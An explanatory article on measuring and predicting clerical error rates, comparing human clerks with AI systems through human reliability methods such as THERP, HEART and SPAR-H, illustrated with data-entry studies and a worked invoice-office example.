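# Comparing AI and human error rates on clerical tasks with human reliability methods

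## Clerical errors and the study of human reliability

Clerical errors are mistakes in routine information work, such as mistyping a digit on an invoice, copying a birth date from the wrong patient's file, or posting a payment to the wrong account. As organisations hand this work to AI systems, they need to know whether they will get more mistakes or fewer, which requires a way to measure both human and AI errors. Human reliability analysis (HRA), a branch of safety engineering, has provided methods for measuring human error since the 1950s. Its practitioners identify the errors a person might make in a task, model how those errors lead to failure, and estimate how likely the errors are.

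A manager deciding whether an AI system is more accurate than the clerks usually starts with a single number, such as a vendor's claim that the system is 99% accurate. To make the comparison, the manager also needs to know what the 99% is a percentage of, who decided which answers were right, and whether anyone fixed some of the errors before the count.

### What "99% accurate" can mean

A clerical task is routine information work with a checkable right answer, such as copying, extracting, coding, filing, reconciling or calculating. Typing the total from a paper invoice into an accounts system is a clerical task, but writing a letter of condolence isn't, because it has no checkable right answer.

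An error rate for such a task needs a denominator, and the natural one is the number of error opportunities, meaning occasions on which a person or a system could make a given error. The idea comes from HRA. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define the human error probability (HEP) as the number of times people made a particular error divided by the number of chances they had to make it. They had earlier called this the "human error rate", but dropped the phrase because some readers took any rate to be a rate per hour. Clerical error rates are likewise errors per opportunity, however long the work takes.

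Suppose an office enters 10,000 invoices with 20 fields each (supplier, date, amount, tax code and so on), or 200,000 fields in all. If each field counts as one opportunity for error, the field error rate is the number of wrong fields divided by the number of fields inspected. The record error rate is the share of invoices with at least one wrong field. An advertised 99% accuracy could refer to fields, whole invoices or characters, which testers of text-reading software often count. The table shows what each reading would mean for the office, assuming every field is eight characters long. The ranges run from errors bunched as tightly as possible to errors spread as widely as possible.

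| If 99% refers to | Wrong fields | Invoices with at least one wrong field |
|---|---|---|
| characters | 2,000 to 16,000 | 100 to 10,000 |
| fields | 2,000 | 100 to 2,000 |
| invoices | 100 to 2,000 | 100 |

The worst case has 160 times as many wrong fields as the best, yet a vendor could truthfully call both "99% accurate". The confusion can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the manager knows from past audits that the clerks get one invoice in twenty wrong, which is 95% accuracy per invoice, while the vendor's 99% is per field. If each of the clerks' 500 bad invoices has a single wrong field, the clerks make 500 field errors and the AI system makes 2,000, four times as many despite its higher accuracy figure.

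Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside the limits of tolerance set by the system, without implying that the person is to blame. On an invoice, writing "Ltd" instead of "Limited" is within tolerance if the payment software treats the two as the same supplier, but it is an error if the software opens a duplicate account.

Measured error rates also depend on the answer key, or reference standard, which is the set of answers that the people counting errors treat as correct. In an office, the most convenient answer key is the clerks' own past entries. If the clerks got 1% of those fields wrong, a flawless system would score 99%, and a system that reproduced all the clerks' mistakes would score 100%. Research has the same problem. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts the best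 scores on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, at around 99.9%, or about ten mistakes on the 10,000 test images. A handful of the images are ambiguous, and a commenter added that others are mislabeled, so it's hard to know how many of the ten are the software's errors.

Error rates also depend on when errors are counted. Another commenter guessed that existing digit-readers could reach six or seven nines (99.9999% or better) if they answered "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of digits. That may be optimistic, and a third commenter doubted it, but it shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on coverage, the share of items a system completes without sending them to a person. A vendor who quotes accuracy on the easiest four-fifths of invoices leaves out the hardest fifth, which clerks still have to process. Human error rates have a similar problem. A clerk's error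 rate after a supervisor has checked the work reflects both people's efforts, and shouldn't be compared with the error rate of a machine's unreviewed output.

### Where human reliability analysis came from

The methods began in nuclear weapons work. Sandia Corporation, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, was estimating how much human errors degraded a weapon system about ten years before Swain (1963) publicly described the procedure in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*. For the earlier work, Swain cites a secret bomb-design study of May 1953. By 1963 the procedure was called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, traces its introduction to a symposium that Alan Swain led in November 1962. Swain credited a Sandia colleague, L. W. Rook, who had described the method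 earlier in 1962 as a way of reducing mistakes in industrial production. One of the first uses of THERP was therefore in repetitive factory work, which is much closer to data entry than work in a reactor control room is.

Nuclear safety analysts adopted the methods in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) used THERP to include operators' mistakes in its estimates of accident risk. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes the study as the end of a frustrating, decades-long search for accident probabilities. After the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, Swain and Guttmann's handbook, issued as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983, became central to the US nuclear regulator's approach to human error. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that analysts could seldom count the errors they cared about, and Boring notes that they often relied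 on expert judgement instead. Errors in an invoice office are common enough to count in any week.

In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kelly and Boring (2009) divide an analysis into three phases. First, the analyst identifies the possible errors and the situations that make them likely. In the invoice office, these errors might include swapping two digits in an amount, picking the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, or skipping the tax code. Next, the analyst models how each error could lead to a failure. A swapped digit leads to a wrong payment only if the check against the purchase order also fails, so the model needs a branch for that check. Finally, the analyst quantifies the model by assigning an HEP to each error and each failed check, then combining the HEPs.

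Boring gives nominal human error probabilities for skilled actions of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Over 200,000 fields, that would mean 200 to 2,000 errors. A machine that gets 99% of fields right would make 2,000 errors, the worst result in that range. However, the figures come from a discipline centred on nuclear plants, so they may not apply to keying invoices.

The analysis can also look for the causes of errors. Swain and Guttmann held that in well-structured work most errors stem from the procedures, the equipment and the management, and relatively few from the person. They wrote that when maintenance workers ignore a written procedure, the investigator should first ask why, and will nearly always find that the procedure is inconvenient to use. An analyst applying this approach to invoice entry would examine the layout of the entry screen before examining the clerk.

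### Two opposed intuitions

People who write about AI disagree sharply about how reliable humans are. *Humans are very reliable agents* argues for the high estimate, mostly from accident statistics. The United States has around one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. Airlines make about 40 million commercial flights a year, with only a handful of fatal crashes. If a pilot has 100 chances per flight to crash the plane, the pilot's failure rate is about one in a billion. The post compares these rates with that of a text-generation model that its developers had worked hard to make reliable, which scored 99.997%, or one failure in about 33,000. The machine figures are from 2022 and well out of date, but the argument about people doesn't depend on them.

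A later post on the same forum argues that people would also fail a test sceptics often apply to language models. The sceptics cite hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) and simple mistakes as proof that the models don't understand what they are doing. Studies of human error find surprisingly high error rates on basic tasks, sometimes even after double-checking, but discussions of AI tend to omit the human comparison or assume a person who never makes mistakes.

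Both camps can point to real numbers. The trouble is that the first is counting disasters and the second is counting slips.

### Slips and accidents

A slip turns into an accident only if nobody catches it and if it then does harm. As a rough formula:

accident rate = slip rate × share of slips that nobody catches × share of uncaught slips that do harm

All three terms are per opportunity or per slip, and the last two can be very small. Swain and Guttmann warned against equating an error with its consequences. In their example, an operator spills a cup of coffee in a control room. If the coffee lands on the floor instead of the control panel, they call the spill a no-cost error. It still deserves attention because next time the coffee may land somewhere worse.

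Aviation offers the clearest evidence because observers have sat in on ordinary flights and counted errors. The Flight Safety Foundation reports an average of 2.1 unintentional crew errors per flight on flights where the crew broke no rules deliberately. If that average held across the 40 million flights in the forum post's estimate, crews would make about 84 million errors a year, while only a handful of flights end in fatal crashes. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), who worked on this kind of observation, assume that flight crews make errors every day and that what matters is how they manage them. A commenter under the post recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes, which would be far more than two on most flights. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of error.

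Other industries look similar. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) cites estimates that erroneous human actions account for 60 to 90% of system failures, but it also calls accident rates in complex systems demonstrably low. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of the failures that happened, however rare they were. The report explains the low rates with James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which a system has several layers of defence, each with holes, and harm occurs only when the holes line up. Some errors therefore do no harm for a long time. At Three Mile Island, staff had shut off standby pumps, which mattered only once the plant needed the cooling water. Similarly, a wrong bank account number in a supplier's file is harmless until the next payment run.

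The following numbers for the invoice office are invented but not outlandish. The clerks get 1% of fields wrong, or 2,000 fields. Later checks catch nine in ten of those errors, and one in twenty of the remaining 200 causes a wrong payment, which makes ten wrong payments. The clerks are therefore 99% accurate if we count slips, but 99.995% reliable if we count wrong payments per field. Suppose a vendor offers a system that gets 99.9% of fields right before any checking. Its slip rate is a tenth of the clerks', yet it looks twenty times worse when compared with their 99.995%. The forum post's comparison of drivers with a text model has the same flaw, and one commenter objected that it's unfair to compare accuracy at classification with accuracy at avoiding catastrophe.

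Many studies of human error are laboratory experiments, but a high error rate on a simple laboratory task doesn't by itself show that office workers make many mistakes. Swain cautioned in 1963 that university researchers often designed their tasks to produce plenty of errors so that they could use fewer subjects. He wrote that error rates in ordinary operations were often at least two orders of magnitude lower. A data bank that Sandia relied on multiplied laboratory rates by about 0.008 to adjust for this difference. Swain had trained military and industrial operators in mind, and whether the difference is nearly as large for clerks would have to be measured.

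Jobs also differ in how much their surroundings protect against errors. A driver who drifts out of lane sees it at once and steers back, and commenters on the post attribute much of human safety to this kind of quick feedback. Clerical work has less of it. A supplier will telephone about an underpayment but may not report an overpayment, and a wrong cost code can go unnoticed in the ledger for years. The record of drivers and pilots is therefore weak evidence about clerks, whose slips may go uncorrected more often even if they are no more frequent.

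It is an even weaker guide to what happens when a machine replaces the clerk. Another commenter observed that everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes people tend to make. An office compares amounts with purchase orders because clerks mistype amounts. If an AI system rarely mistypes an amount but occasionally enters a plausible invoice number that appears nowhere on the page, the old check may not catch the error. The office could then have fewer slips but more wrong payments than before.

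## How often people make clerical errors

A clinical trial depends on thousands of values copied from patient files or typed in from paper forms, and some research teams check these values against the originals to count the clerical errors. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled the error rates from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008.

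The papers cover four methods. In medical record abstraction, a person reads a patient's file and records the values that the study needs. In single entry, one person types the answers from a structured form into a database. In double entry, two people type the same form independently and a third person settles any mismatches. In optical scanning, software recognises characters or ticked boxes on a paper form.

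Abstraction had the highest pooled field error rate, at 6.57%, followed by optical scanning at 0.74%, single entry at 0.29% and double entry at 0.14%. At those rates, 13,140 of the invoice office's 200,000 fields would be wrong with abstraction, 1,480 with scanning, 580 with single entry and 280 with double entry.

The results behind these averages ranged from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields, or 0.02% to 27.84%. The lowest rate came from scanning and the highest from abstraction, but rates also varied widely within some methods. Abstraction ranged from 0.70% to 27.84% and single entry from 0.04% to 6.5%. Double entry varied less, from 0.04% to 0.33%. Garza and colleagues calculated these averages and ranges after dropping nine results whose distance from the pooled estimate was more than three times the expected scatter, which left 84 papers. The full set therefore varies at least this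 much.

The 95% confidence interval for abstraction, 5.51% to 7.72%, expresses uncertainty about the average of many studies. It is a poor guide to the error rate at another hospital or office. A quarter of the results had error rates of 9.04% or higher.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of papers suggests. Only eight of the 93 papers had a comparison group, and most of the others mentioned an error rate while reporting something else. Research teams count errors differently, which can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Teams with high error rates also have less reason to publish them. Garza and colleagues expect these biases to make the published rates too low.

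### Typing the same sheets three ways

The pooled error rate for double entry is about half the rate for single entry. The two rates come from different teams working on different forms, so their ratio is a poor guide to how much a second typing would reduce errors in any one office.

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to single entry, visual checking or double entry, trained them, and had each student enter the same 30 data sheets. The visual checkers typed everything once and then compared the screen with the paper. The double-entry students typed everything twice and corrected the mismatches the computer flagged. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry, and it wasn't significantly better than single entry with no checking.

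The experimenters had reported average error counts in 2009, from a slightly different tally of students. Students left an average of 11.59 errors each with single entry, 10.21 with visual checking and 0.38 with double entry. Each student had 1,260 values to enter, so the error rates per field were about 0.9%, 0.8% and 0.03%. Double entry took 48 minutes on average, compared with 31 for single entry.

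The single-entry error rate of 0.9% is about three times the pooled clinical rate, probably in part because none of the students had done data entry before. However, the averages leave out six students who made much bigger mistakes, such as typing two ten-question blocks in the wrong order. An office couldn't exclude errors like these, and a clerk who swaps two columns for an afternoon could easily do more damage than a month of ordinary typing errors.

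Later experiments with planted errors also favoured double entry. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, a 2011 conference presentation, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues asked 38 students to check 680 values. Visual checkers left an average of about 12 errors, compared with about 0.5 for double-entry students. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with 412 students. Whenever double-entry students left an error, they had made their two entries match each other, sometimes by introducing a new mistake. The researchers suggest having a new person correct the mismatches, with instructions to match the original sheet.

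### One protocol, four sites

Error rates can differ widely even among offices that follow the same procedure. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) describes a malaria study with four sites in Mali, Senegal and The Gambia, all using the same forms and database software. Two clerks at each site typed the paper forms independently, and a supervisor settled mismatches by checking the originals. Before those corrections, the field error rates ranged from about 0.015% to 2.12%.

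| Site | Values entered | Errors | Field error rate | Participants with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambissara, The Gambia | 1,432,503 | 212 | 0.015% | 7.9% |
| Madina Fall, Senegal | 1,475,704 | 400 | 0.027% | 16.6% |
| Dangassa, Mali | 1,505,300 | 23,099 | 1.5% | 44.2% |
| Dioro, Mali | 1,058,853 | 22,479 | 2.1% | 44.2% |

The error rate at the worst site was more than 140 times the rate at the best. The overall rate across all four sites was 0.84%, which is not close to the rate at any one of them.

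Participants with any errors had between one and two each in Gambissara and Madina Fall, but more than 30 each at the two Malian sites, Dangassa and Dioro. Stray keystrokes are unlikely to produce that many errors in one person's data, so a skipped page or a run of answers in the wrong columns seems a better explanation. Both Malian sites began with offline entry because their internet connections were slow, which may have contributed.

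Shaffer and colleagues report a final error rate of 0% at every site, but this means only that no mismatches remained. The comparison couldn't reveal an error if both clerks typed the same wrong value. *Human reliability as a source of error in research* (de Quiros, Lopez and colleagues, 2008) found that even one person typing the same forms twice can repeat mistakes. Two people each typed 105 questionnaires from a survey of Australian workplaces, then typed them all again, making 28,140 entries in all. The researchers found 138 errors (0.5%). One typist had made 14 identical errors in both passes, which the researchers found only by comparing that person's work with the other's. Six errors, three from each typist, were on a single question, which suggests that the form was partly responsible.

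Error rates also vary between clerks. Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues (2020), in *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, compared two clerks' entries at each of four drug trials with the corrected data. The clerks, who were typing counts of parasite eggs from laboratory forms, got 201 of 28,980 entries wrong (0.69%). One clerk in Brazil made no errors in 1,710 entries, while one in Tanzania made 62 in 3,636 (1.71%).

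Vlaminck and colleagues think the Brazilian clerk's error rate was lower partly because few of the children tested in Brazil had worms, so most of the entries were zeros. The clerks in Tanzania had many more nonzero numbers to type, so the difference in error rates doesn't show that the Brazilian clerk was a better typist. Invoices also have easy fields. If every supplier bills in pounds, the currency field adds 10,000 opportunities for error to the office's denominator but hardly any errors.

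### Copying, interpreting and calculating

The pooled error rate for abstraction is more than 20 times the rate for single entry. Both tasks end with a person recording a value, but the difference lies in how the person finds it. Someone typing from a form copies the answer from a marked box. An abstractor has to decide where in the file to look, and the file may give two dates for the same event or describe a condition without naming it. On an invoice, the clerk can copy the invoice number but has to choose a cost code by working out what the office bought and what it was for.

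Clear instructions seem to make interpretation more reliable. *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) followed 30 US sites that were abstracting the files of newborns with opioid withdrawal. The abstractors had training and a written guide before they started. At intervals, a second person at the site abstracted a sample of the same files without seeing the first person's work. The coordinating team then reviewed every mismatch with both abstractors, using the patient's file to decide who was right.

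The first abstractors made 573 errors in 215 files, which is 3.04% of the fields they filled in, or about 1.2% if blank fields are counted. The rate fell by about half a percentage point with each further round of checks. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, later pooled the results site by site and got 2.57% of filled fields, compared with 6.57% in the older literature. The study had no control group, and its 30 sites may have differed from those in the older studies in other ways, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the training and checks.

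For calculation, the best-known figures come from research on spreadsheets. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) draws on studies from several fields to estimate what he calls base error rates, the long-run average number of errors per 100 actions. He estimates a rate of 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial mental work, such as writing, calculating or programming. Four large collections of software inspections, for example, found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone on spreadsheets got 3.9% of cells wrong on average.

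Working spreadsheets may have slightly lower error rates, perhaps because their owners have already found some of the mistakes. Two of the audits that Panko lists reported error rates per cell, ranging from 1.2% to 2.5%. These rates are still high enough that most large spreadsheets contain errors. Auditors closely examined 85 spreadsheets and found errors in 94% of them.

People make errors much more often when they have to work out an answer than when they copy one, but error rates aren't clearly higher for calculating than for interpreting. The spreadsheet rate of 3.9% is lower than the pooled rate for abstraction and not far above the 3% that trained abstractors achieved.

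The kinds of mistakes people make in spreadsheets are consistent with this. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions, and only 23% were mechanical, such as typing the wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. If the same split held across the 14 laboratory studies, people would have made mechanical errors in about 0.9% of cells, which is close to the rate for students doing single entry. In another experiment, only 3% of the errors were mechanical, so the true figure could be far lower.

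Most jobs mix these tasks. Suppose that 15 of the 20 fields on each invoice are plain copying, three need interpretation and two need a calculation. At the pooled rates, the clerks would make 435 errors in copying, 1,971 in interpretation and 780 in calculation. In total, 3,186 fields would be wrong, or 1.6%. The rates come from hospitals and laboratories, so these figures are not a forecast. The five fields that need interpretation or calculation would account for 86% of the errors, so an AI system that copied perfectly but did everything else as well as the clerks would remove only about one error in seven.

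### Medical figures and an office in 2026

Garza and colleagues ended their review at 2008 because researchers were by then moving from paper forms to typing directly into web-based systems, and papers seldom made clear which steps the staff had followed. Error rates from the 1980s and 1990s may no longer apply in 2026.

Newer measurements of copying vary about as much as the old ones. A 2026 paper, *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, reports a 1.60% error rate after a first transcription of old case lists. Transcribing the lists a second time and correcting any differences against the original document lowered the rate only to 1.01%, which is seven times the pooled rate for double entry.

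Other recent rates are much lower. In *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method*, a 2025 study of an andrology (semen-testing) laboratory, staff using paper forms got 0.07% of entries wrong in the first phase and 0.05% in the second. With a new electronic method, staff got 0.17% wrong in the first phase, while they were learning it, and made one error in 18,752 entries in the second.

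*A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil* (2022) gives a less direct measurement. Health workers typed questionnaires into an online platform, and technical staff scanned the same questionnaires. The two versions disagreed on 2.67% of answers at the first comparison. At least one version must be wrong wherever they disagree, so the error rates for typing and scanning must have added up to at least 2.67%. The pooled rates for single entry and scanning add up to only 1.03%.

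The age of the data therefore seems to matter less than the kind of work. None of these studies counted errors in invoices, billing codes, benefit claims or tax returns. Medical coding, which means reading a patient's file and assigning standard codes for the diagnoses and treatments, is probably more like abstraction than typing. Benefits and tax work may also involve a lot of interpretation, and accounts payable involves both typing and interpretation. These are guesses based on the nature of the tasks, and an actual error count from any of these offices would be better evidence.

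Statistics on wrong payments wouldn't settle the matter either, because a wrong payment can begin with a supplier's or claimant's own mistake.

Error rates in an ordinary office may be higher than the published rates, for two reasons. In the drug trials that Vlaminck and colleagues studied, staff knew somebody would check their work. Most answers in the student experiment were a single letter or digit, whereas a clerk typing a ten-digit invoice number has ten chances to hit the wrong key.

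Other differences favour office clerks, who see the same suppliers every month and use software that can reject an impossible date or a supplier number that doesn't exist. Neither the copying rates nor the abstraction rates apply where software reads the invoice and the clerk only confirms the result, because that is a different job.

For plain copying, 0.3% to 1% seems a reasonable starting assumption, and it falls within the range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 that Boring gives for skilled actions. For fields that need interpretation, the narrowest range the evidence supports is about 1% to 7%. The West African sites suggest that an office could be far better or far worse than average without its staff knowing, so neither range is safe to rely on for long.

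The table gives the measured rates per field, or per cell for spreadsheets.

| Task | Average error rate | Range | Date of papers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, single entry | 0.29% | 0.04% to 6.5% across studies | 1978–2008 | Garza and colleagues |
| Copying survey answers | 0.5% | 0.4% to 0.5% by typist and pass | 2008 | de Quiros and colleagues |
| Copying malaria study forms | 0.84% | 0.015% to 2.12% by site | 2018 | Shaffer and colleagues |
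| Copying parasite counts | 0.69% | 0% to 1.71% by clerk | 2020 | Vlaminck and colleagues |
| Recording laboratory results | 0.05% | 0.01% to 0.17% by method and phase | 2025 | *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method* |
| Transcribing historical case lists | 1.60% | 1.01% after a second transcription and corrections | 2026 | *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* |
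| Copying, double entry | 0.14% | 0.04% to 0.33% across studies | 1978–2008 | Garza and colleagues |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 0.02% to 3.58% across studies | 1978–2008 | Garza and colleagues |
| Interpreting patient files | 6.57% | 0.70% to 27.84% across studies | 1978–2008 | Garza and colleagues |
| Interpreting patient files, with training and repeated checks | 3.04% of filled fields | about 1.2% if blank fields count | 2022 | Garza and colleagues |
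| Calculating in spreadsheets | 3.9% of cells | 1% to 5% for comparable mental tasks | 2016 | Panko |

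## How human reliability methods predict an error rate

Nuclear engineers predict human error rates from published tables because the errors that matter most to them are too rare to count. If the tables also worked for invoices, a manager could estimate the clerks' error rate without checking any entries. Researchers have already measured how often people mistype a form, so we can compare the tables' prediction with their measurements.

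### Entering one invoice with THERP

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes THERP as a series of steps. The analyst visits the workplace, talks through the job with the people who do it, and breaks it into small actions. For each action, the analyst lists the likely errors and looks up a nominal HEP, the probability of the error under ordinary conditions. The analyst then adjusts the HEPs for performance-shaping factors such as stress, and allows for dependence between actions and for errors that somebody would catch. Bell and Swain advise keeping even errors that seem unlikely and testing how much they change the result.

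A clerk copying one field from an invoice can misread it, mistype it or skip it. The tables in the 1980 draft of Swain and Guttmann's handbook describe instruments and logbooks, so the analyst has to find the closest match for each error.

| Error | Nominal HEP | Uncertainty bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a digital readout | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Misrecording a number of more than three digits | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
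| Omitting an item from a list of more than ten, ticking each one off | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Omitting an item from a list of more than ten, with no ticking off | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Making a mistake in simple arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |

Suppose for now that all 20 fields are long numbers to copy. The error probabilities for reading and recording a field add up to 0.002. If the entry screen does not accept blank fields, there are no omissions and the predicted field error rate is 0.2%, or 400 wrong fields out of 200,000. If the clerks instead tick off each field on a list, omissions add 0.003 and the prediction rises to 0.5%, or 1,000 wrong fields. With neither safeguard, the prediction is 1.2%, or 2,400 wrong fields.

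The pooled error rate for single entry in clinical research was 0.29%, which would be 580 wrong fields. That is between the two lower predictions, but the match is weak evidence that tables describing control rooms can predict clerical errors. The studies behind the pooled rate ranged from 0.04% to 6.5%, and almost any sensible guess would fall within that range.

The two figures also count different things. Swain and Guttmann's HEPs include errors that people correct straight away, such as when a driver tries to put the ignition key in upside down, once in every hundred attempts, and corrects it every time. If a clerk mistypes an amount, notices and retypes it, THERP counts an error, but a researcher comparing the finished data with the paper form would find nothing wrong. Before any credit for self-correction, THERP should therefore predict more errors than the single-entry studies found.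 Its 0.2% prediction is instead lower than the pooled rate, so it is too low by more than the difference between the two figures.

The uncertainty bounds are wide. For the office that ticks off fields, the lower bounds add up to 0.2% and the upper bounds to 2%, or 400 to 4,000 wrong fields. This overstates the range a little, since all three HEPs are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. Bell and Swain also caution that the bounds are subjective judgements and shouldn't be read as statistical confidence limits.

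The prediction also depends heavily on which entry the analyst picks. An invoice has many numbers on one page, so an analyst might decide that it is more like a printing recorder with a large number of readings than a digital readout. The HEP for misreading such a recorder is 0.05, which would raise the prediction for the same office from 0.5% to 5.4%, or 10,800 wrong fields. The choice of edition also changes the result. In the final handbook of 1983, the HEP of 0.001 for recording applies to each digit, so an eight-digit invoice number gets 0.008. That alone would raise the 0.5% prediction to 1.2%.

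### Stress and experience

Swain and Guttmann's multipliers are larger for dynamic tasks, such as monitoring several instruments and deciding what to do, than for step-by-step tasks, which consist of a series of well-defined actions. Copying fields is a step-by-step task. A novice is someone with less than six months in the job.

| Stress level | Step-by-step, experienced | Step-by-step, novice | Dynamic, experienced | Dynamic, novice |
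|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | ×2 | ×2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Optimum | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Moderately high | ×2 | ×4 | ×5 | ×10 |
| Extremely high | HEP of 0.25 | HEP of 0.25 | HEP of 0.25 | HEP of 0.25 |

An office's predicted error rate of 0.5% would double to 1% if the work were so dull that stress was very low, or during a month-end rush. New clerks in a rush would get 2% of fields wrong, or 4,000 in all. At the optimum stress level, new clerks would make no more errors than experienced ones at plain copying. That prediction may be too low for beginners, judging by the error rate of the students who were new to data entry.

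Evidence on how stress affects paperwork is scarce, but Swain and Guttmann describe one experiment. Researchers convinced passengers on a military research flight that their aircraft was about to crash-land in the ocean, and had them fill in two forms before the supposed crash. The error probability on the first form was 0.29, compared with 0.21 for passengers on an uneventful flight. On the second form, completed close to the supposed crash, it was 0.59, compared with 0.37. Fear raised the error rate by 38% on the first form and 59% on the second, less than the doubling THERP applies for moderately high stress. However, the forms were evidently hard even for calm passengers, and an error rate of 37% has little room to double.

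The HEP of 0.25 for extreme stress is a compromise between the results of two studies. One suggested 0.15 for air force crews in emergencies. In the other, a third of army recruits failed completely at a repair task while they believed they were under misdirected artillery fire. Swain and Guttmann judged that reactor operators would do worse than the aircrews and better than the recruits. They regretted the lack of better data, writing that "this kind of rationale is all we have". The smaller multipliers in the table also rest on their judgement.

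### The fields that need interpretation

As before, a more realistic invoice has 15 fields to copy, three to interpret and two to calculate. For 20,000 calculated fields, the handbook's HEP of 0.01 for arithmetic gives 200 errors, before adding any copying mistakes. The rate from spreadsheet experiments gives 780. Many spreadsheet errors are mistakes of logic, so we would expect an HEP for simple arithmetic to be lower.

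The draft handbook has no suitable entry for the interpreted fields, such as the cost code. Swain and Guttmann wrote that they could not estimate errors of judgement. The final edition added a model of diagnosis, but Bell and Swain explain that it estimates how likely a control-room team is to recognise and diagnose an abnormal event as time passes. It would be little help in predicting whether a clerk will book a ladder as maintenance or equipment.

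This is a serious gap for clerical work because THERP is most usable on the part of the job where people make the fewest mistakes, and interpretation would account for most of the office's errors at the pooled rates.

### HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is a quicker method that Jeremy Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s. Instead of splitting the job into small actions, the analyst picks one of a handful of generic task types, each with a nominal HEP. The analyst then lists the error-producing conditions that apply. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of that maximum is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the assessed proportion of effect, and it gives the multiplier for the condition:

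multiplier = (maximum multiplier − 1) × assessed proportion + 1

Invoice entry fits the generic type for routine, highly practised, rapid tasks that need relatively little skill, which has a nominal human error probability of 0.02. Suppose the clerks are slightly short of time and nobody checks most of their work. Shortage of time has a maximum multiplier of 11, and an assessed proportion of 0.1 gives (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2. Lack of independent checking has a maximum multiplier of 3, and an assessed proportion of 0.4 gives 1.8. The predicted error probability is 0.02 × 2 × 1.8 = 0.072.

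The 7.2% could apply to each field or to each invoice. If the task is entering one field, the clerks would get 14,400 fields wrong, about 25 times as many as the pooled rate implies. If the task is entering one invoice, they would make a mistake on 720 invoices. With one wrong field on each, the field error rate would be 0.36%, which is close to the pooled rate. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so an analyst who doesn't first define the error opportunity can be wrong by a factor of 20.

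The choice of task type matters even more. HEART also has a type for completely familiar, well-designed, highly practised tasks, where motivated and well-trained people have time to correct their mistakes. Its nominal HEP is 0.0004. A manager who thinks highly of the clerks might choose this type, drop the multiplier for shortage of time, and keep the multiplier of 1.8 for lack of checking. The per-field prediction then falls to 0.072%, or 144 wrong fields, which is a hundredth of the highest HEART figure.

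SPAR-H is a simplified method for US nuclear plants. The worksheets that Kelly and Boring reproduce start with a human error probability (HEP) of 0.001 for an action and 0.01 for a diagnosis, meaning a step where the person has to work out what is going on. The analyst rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier.

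Under ordinary conditions, copying a field would have an error rate of 0.1%, or 200 wrong fields in all. High experience and a good screen each halve the rate, so together they lower it to 0.025%, or 50 wrong fields. A poor screen multiplies the rate by ten.

Unlike THERP, SPAR-H can produce an error rate for choosing the cost code. The choice takes a diagnosis and an action, so the ordinary rate is 1.1%. If the analyst rates the choice as highly complex, both parts rise fivefold, to a total of 5.5%. The two figures roughly match the range of 1% to 7% that seemed reasonable from the studies of patient files. Without those studies, though, an analyst could not have known which rating to choose.

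Multipliers can also produce impossible answers. A poor screen (×10), incomplete instructions (×20), an inexperienced clerk (×3) and high stress (×2) multiply to 1,200, which would turn the HEP of 0.001 into 1.2. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H analysts therefore use a correction, in which N is the nominal HEP and F is the product of the multipliers:

HEP = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

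In this example the result is 0.55. The correction keeps the result below 1, but it is a mathematical convenience and isn't based on observations of people under four bad conditions at once.

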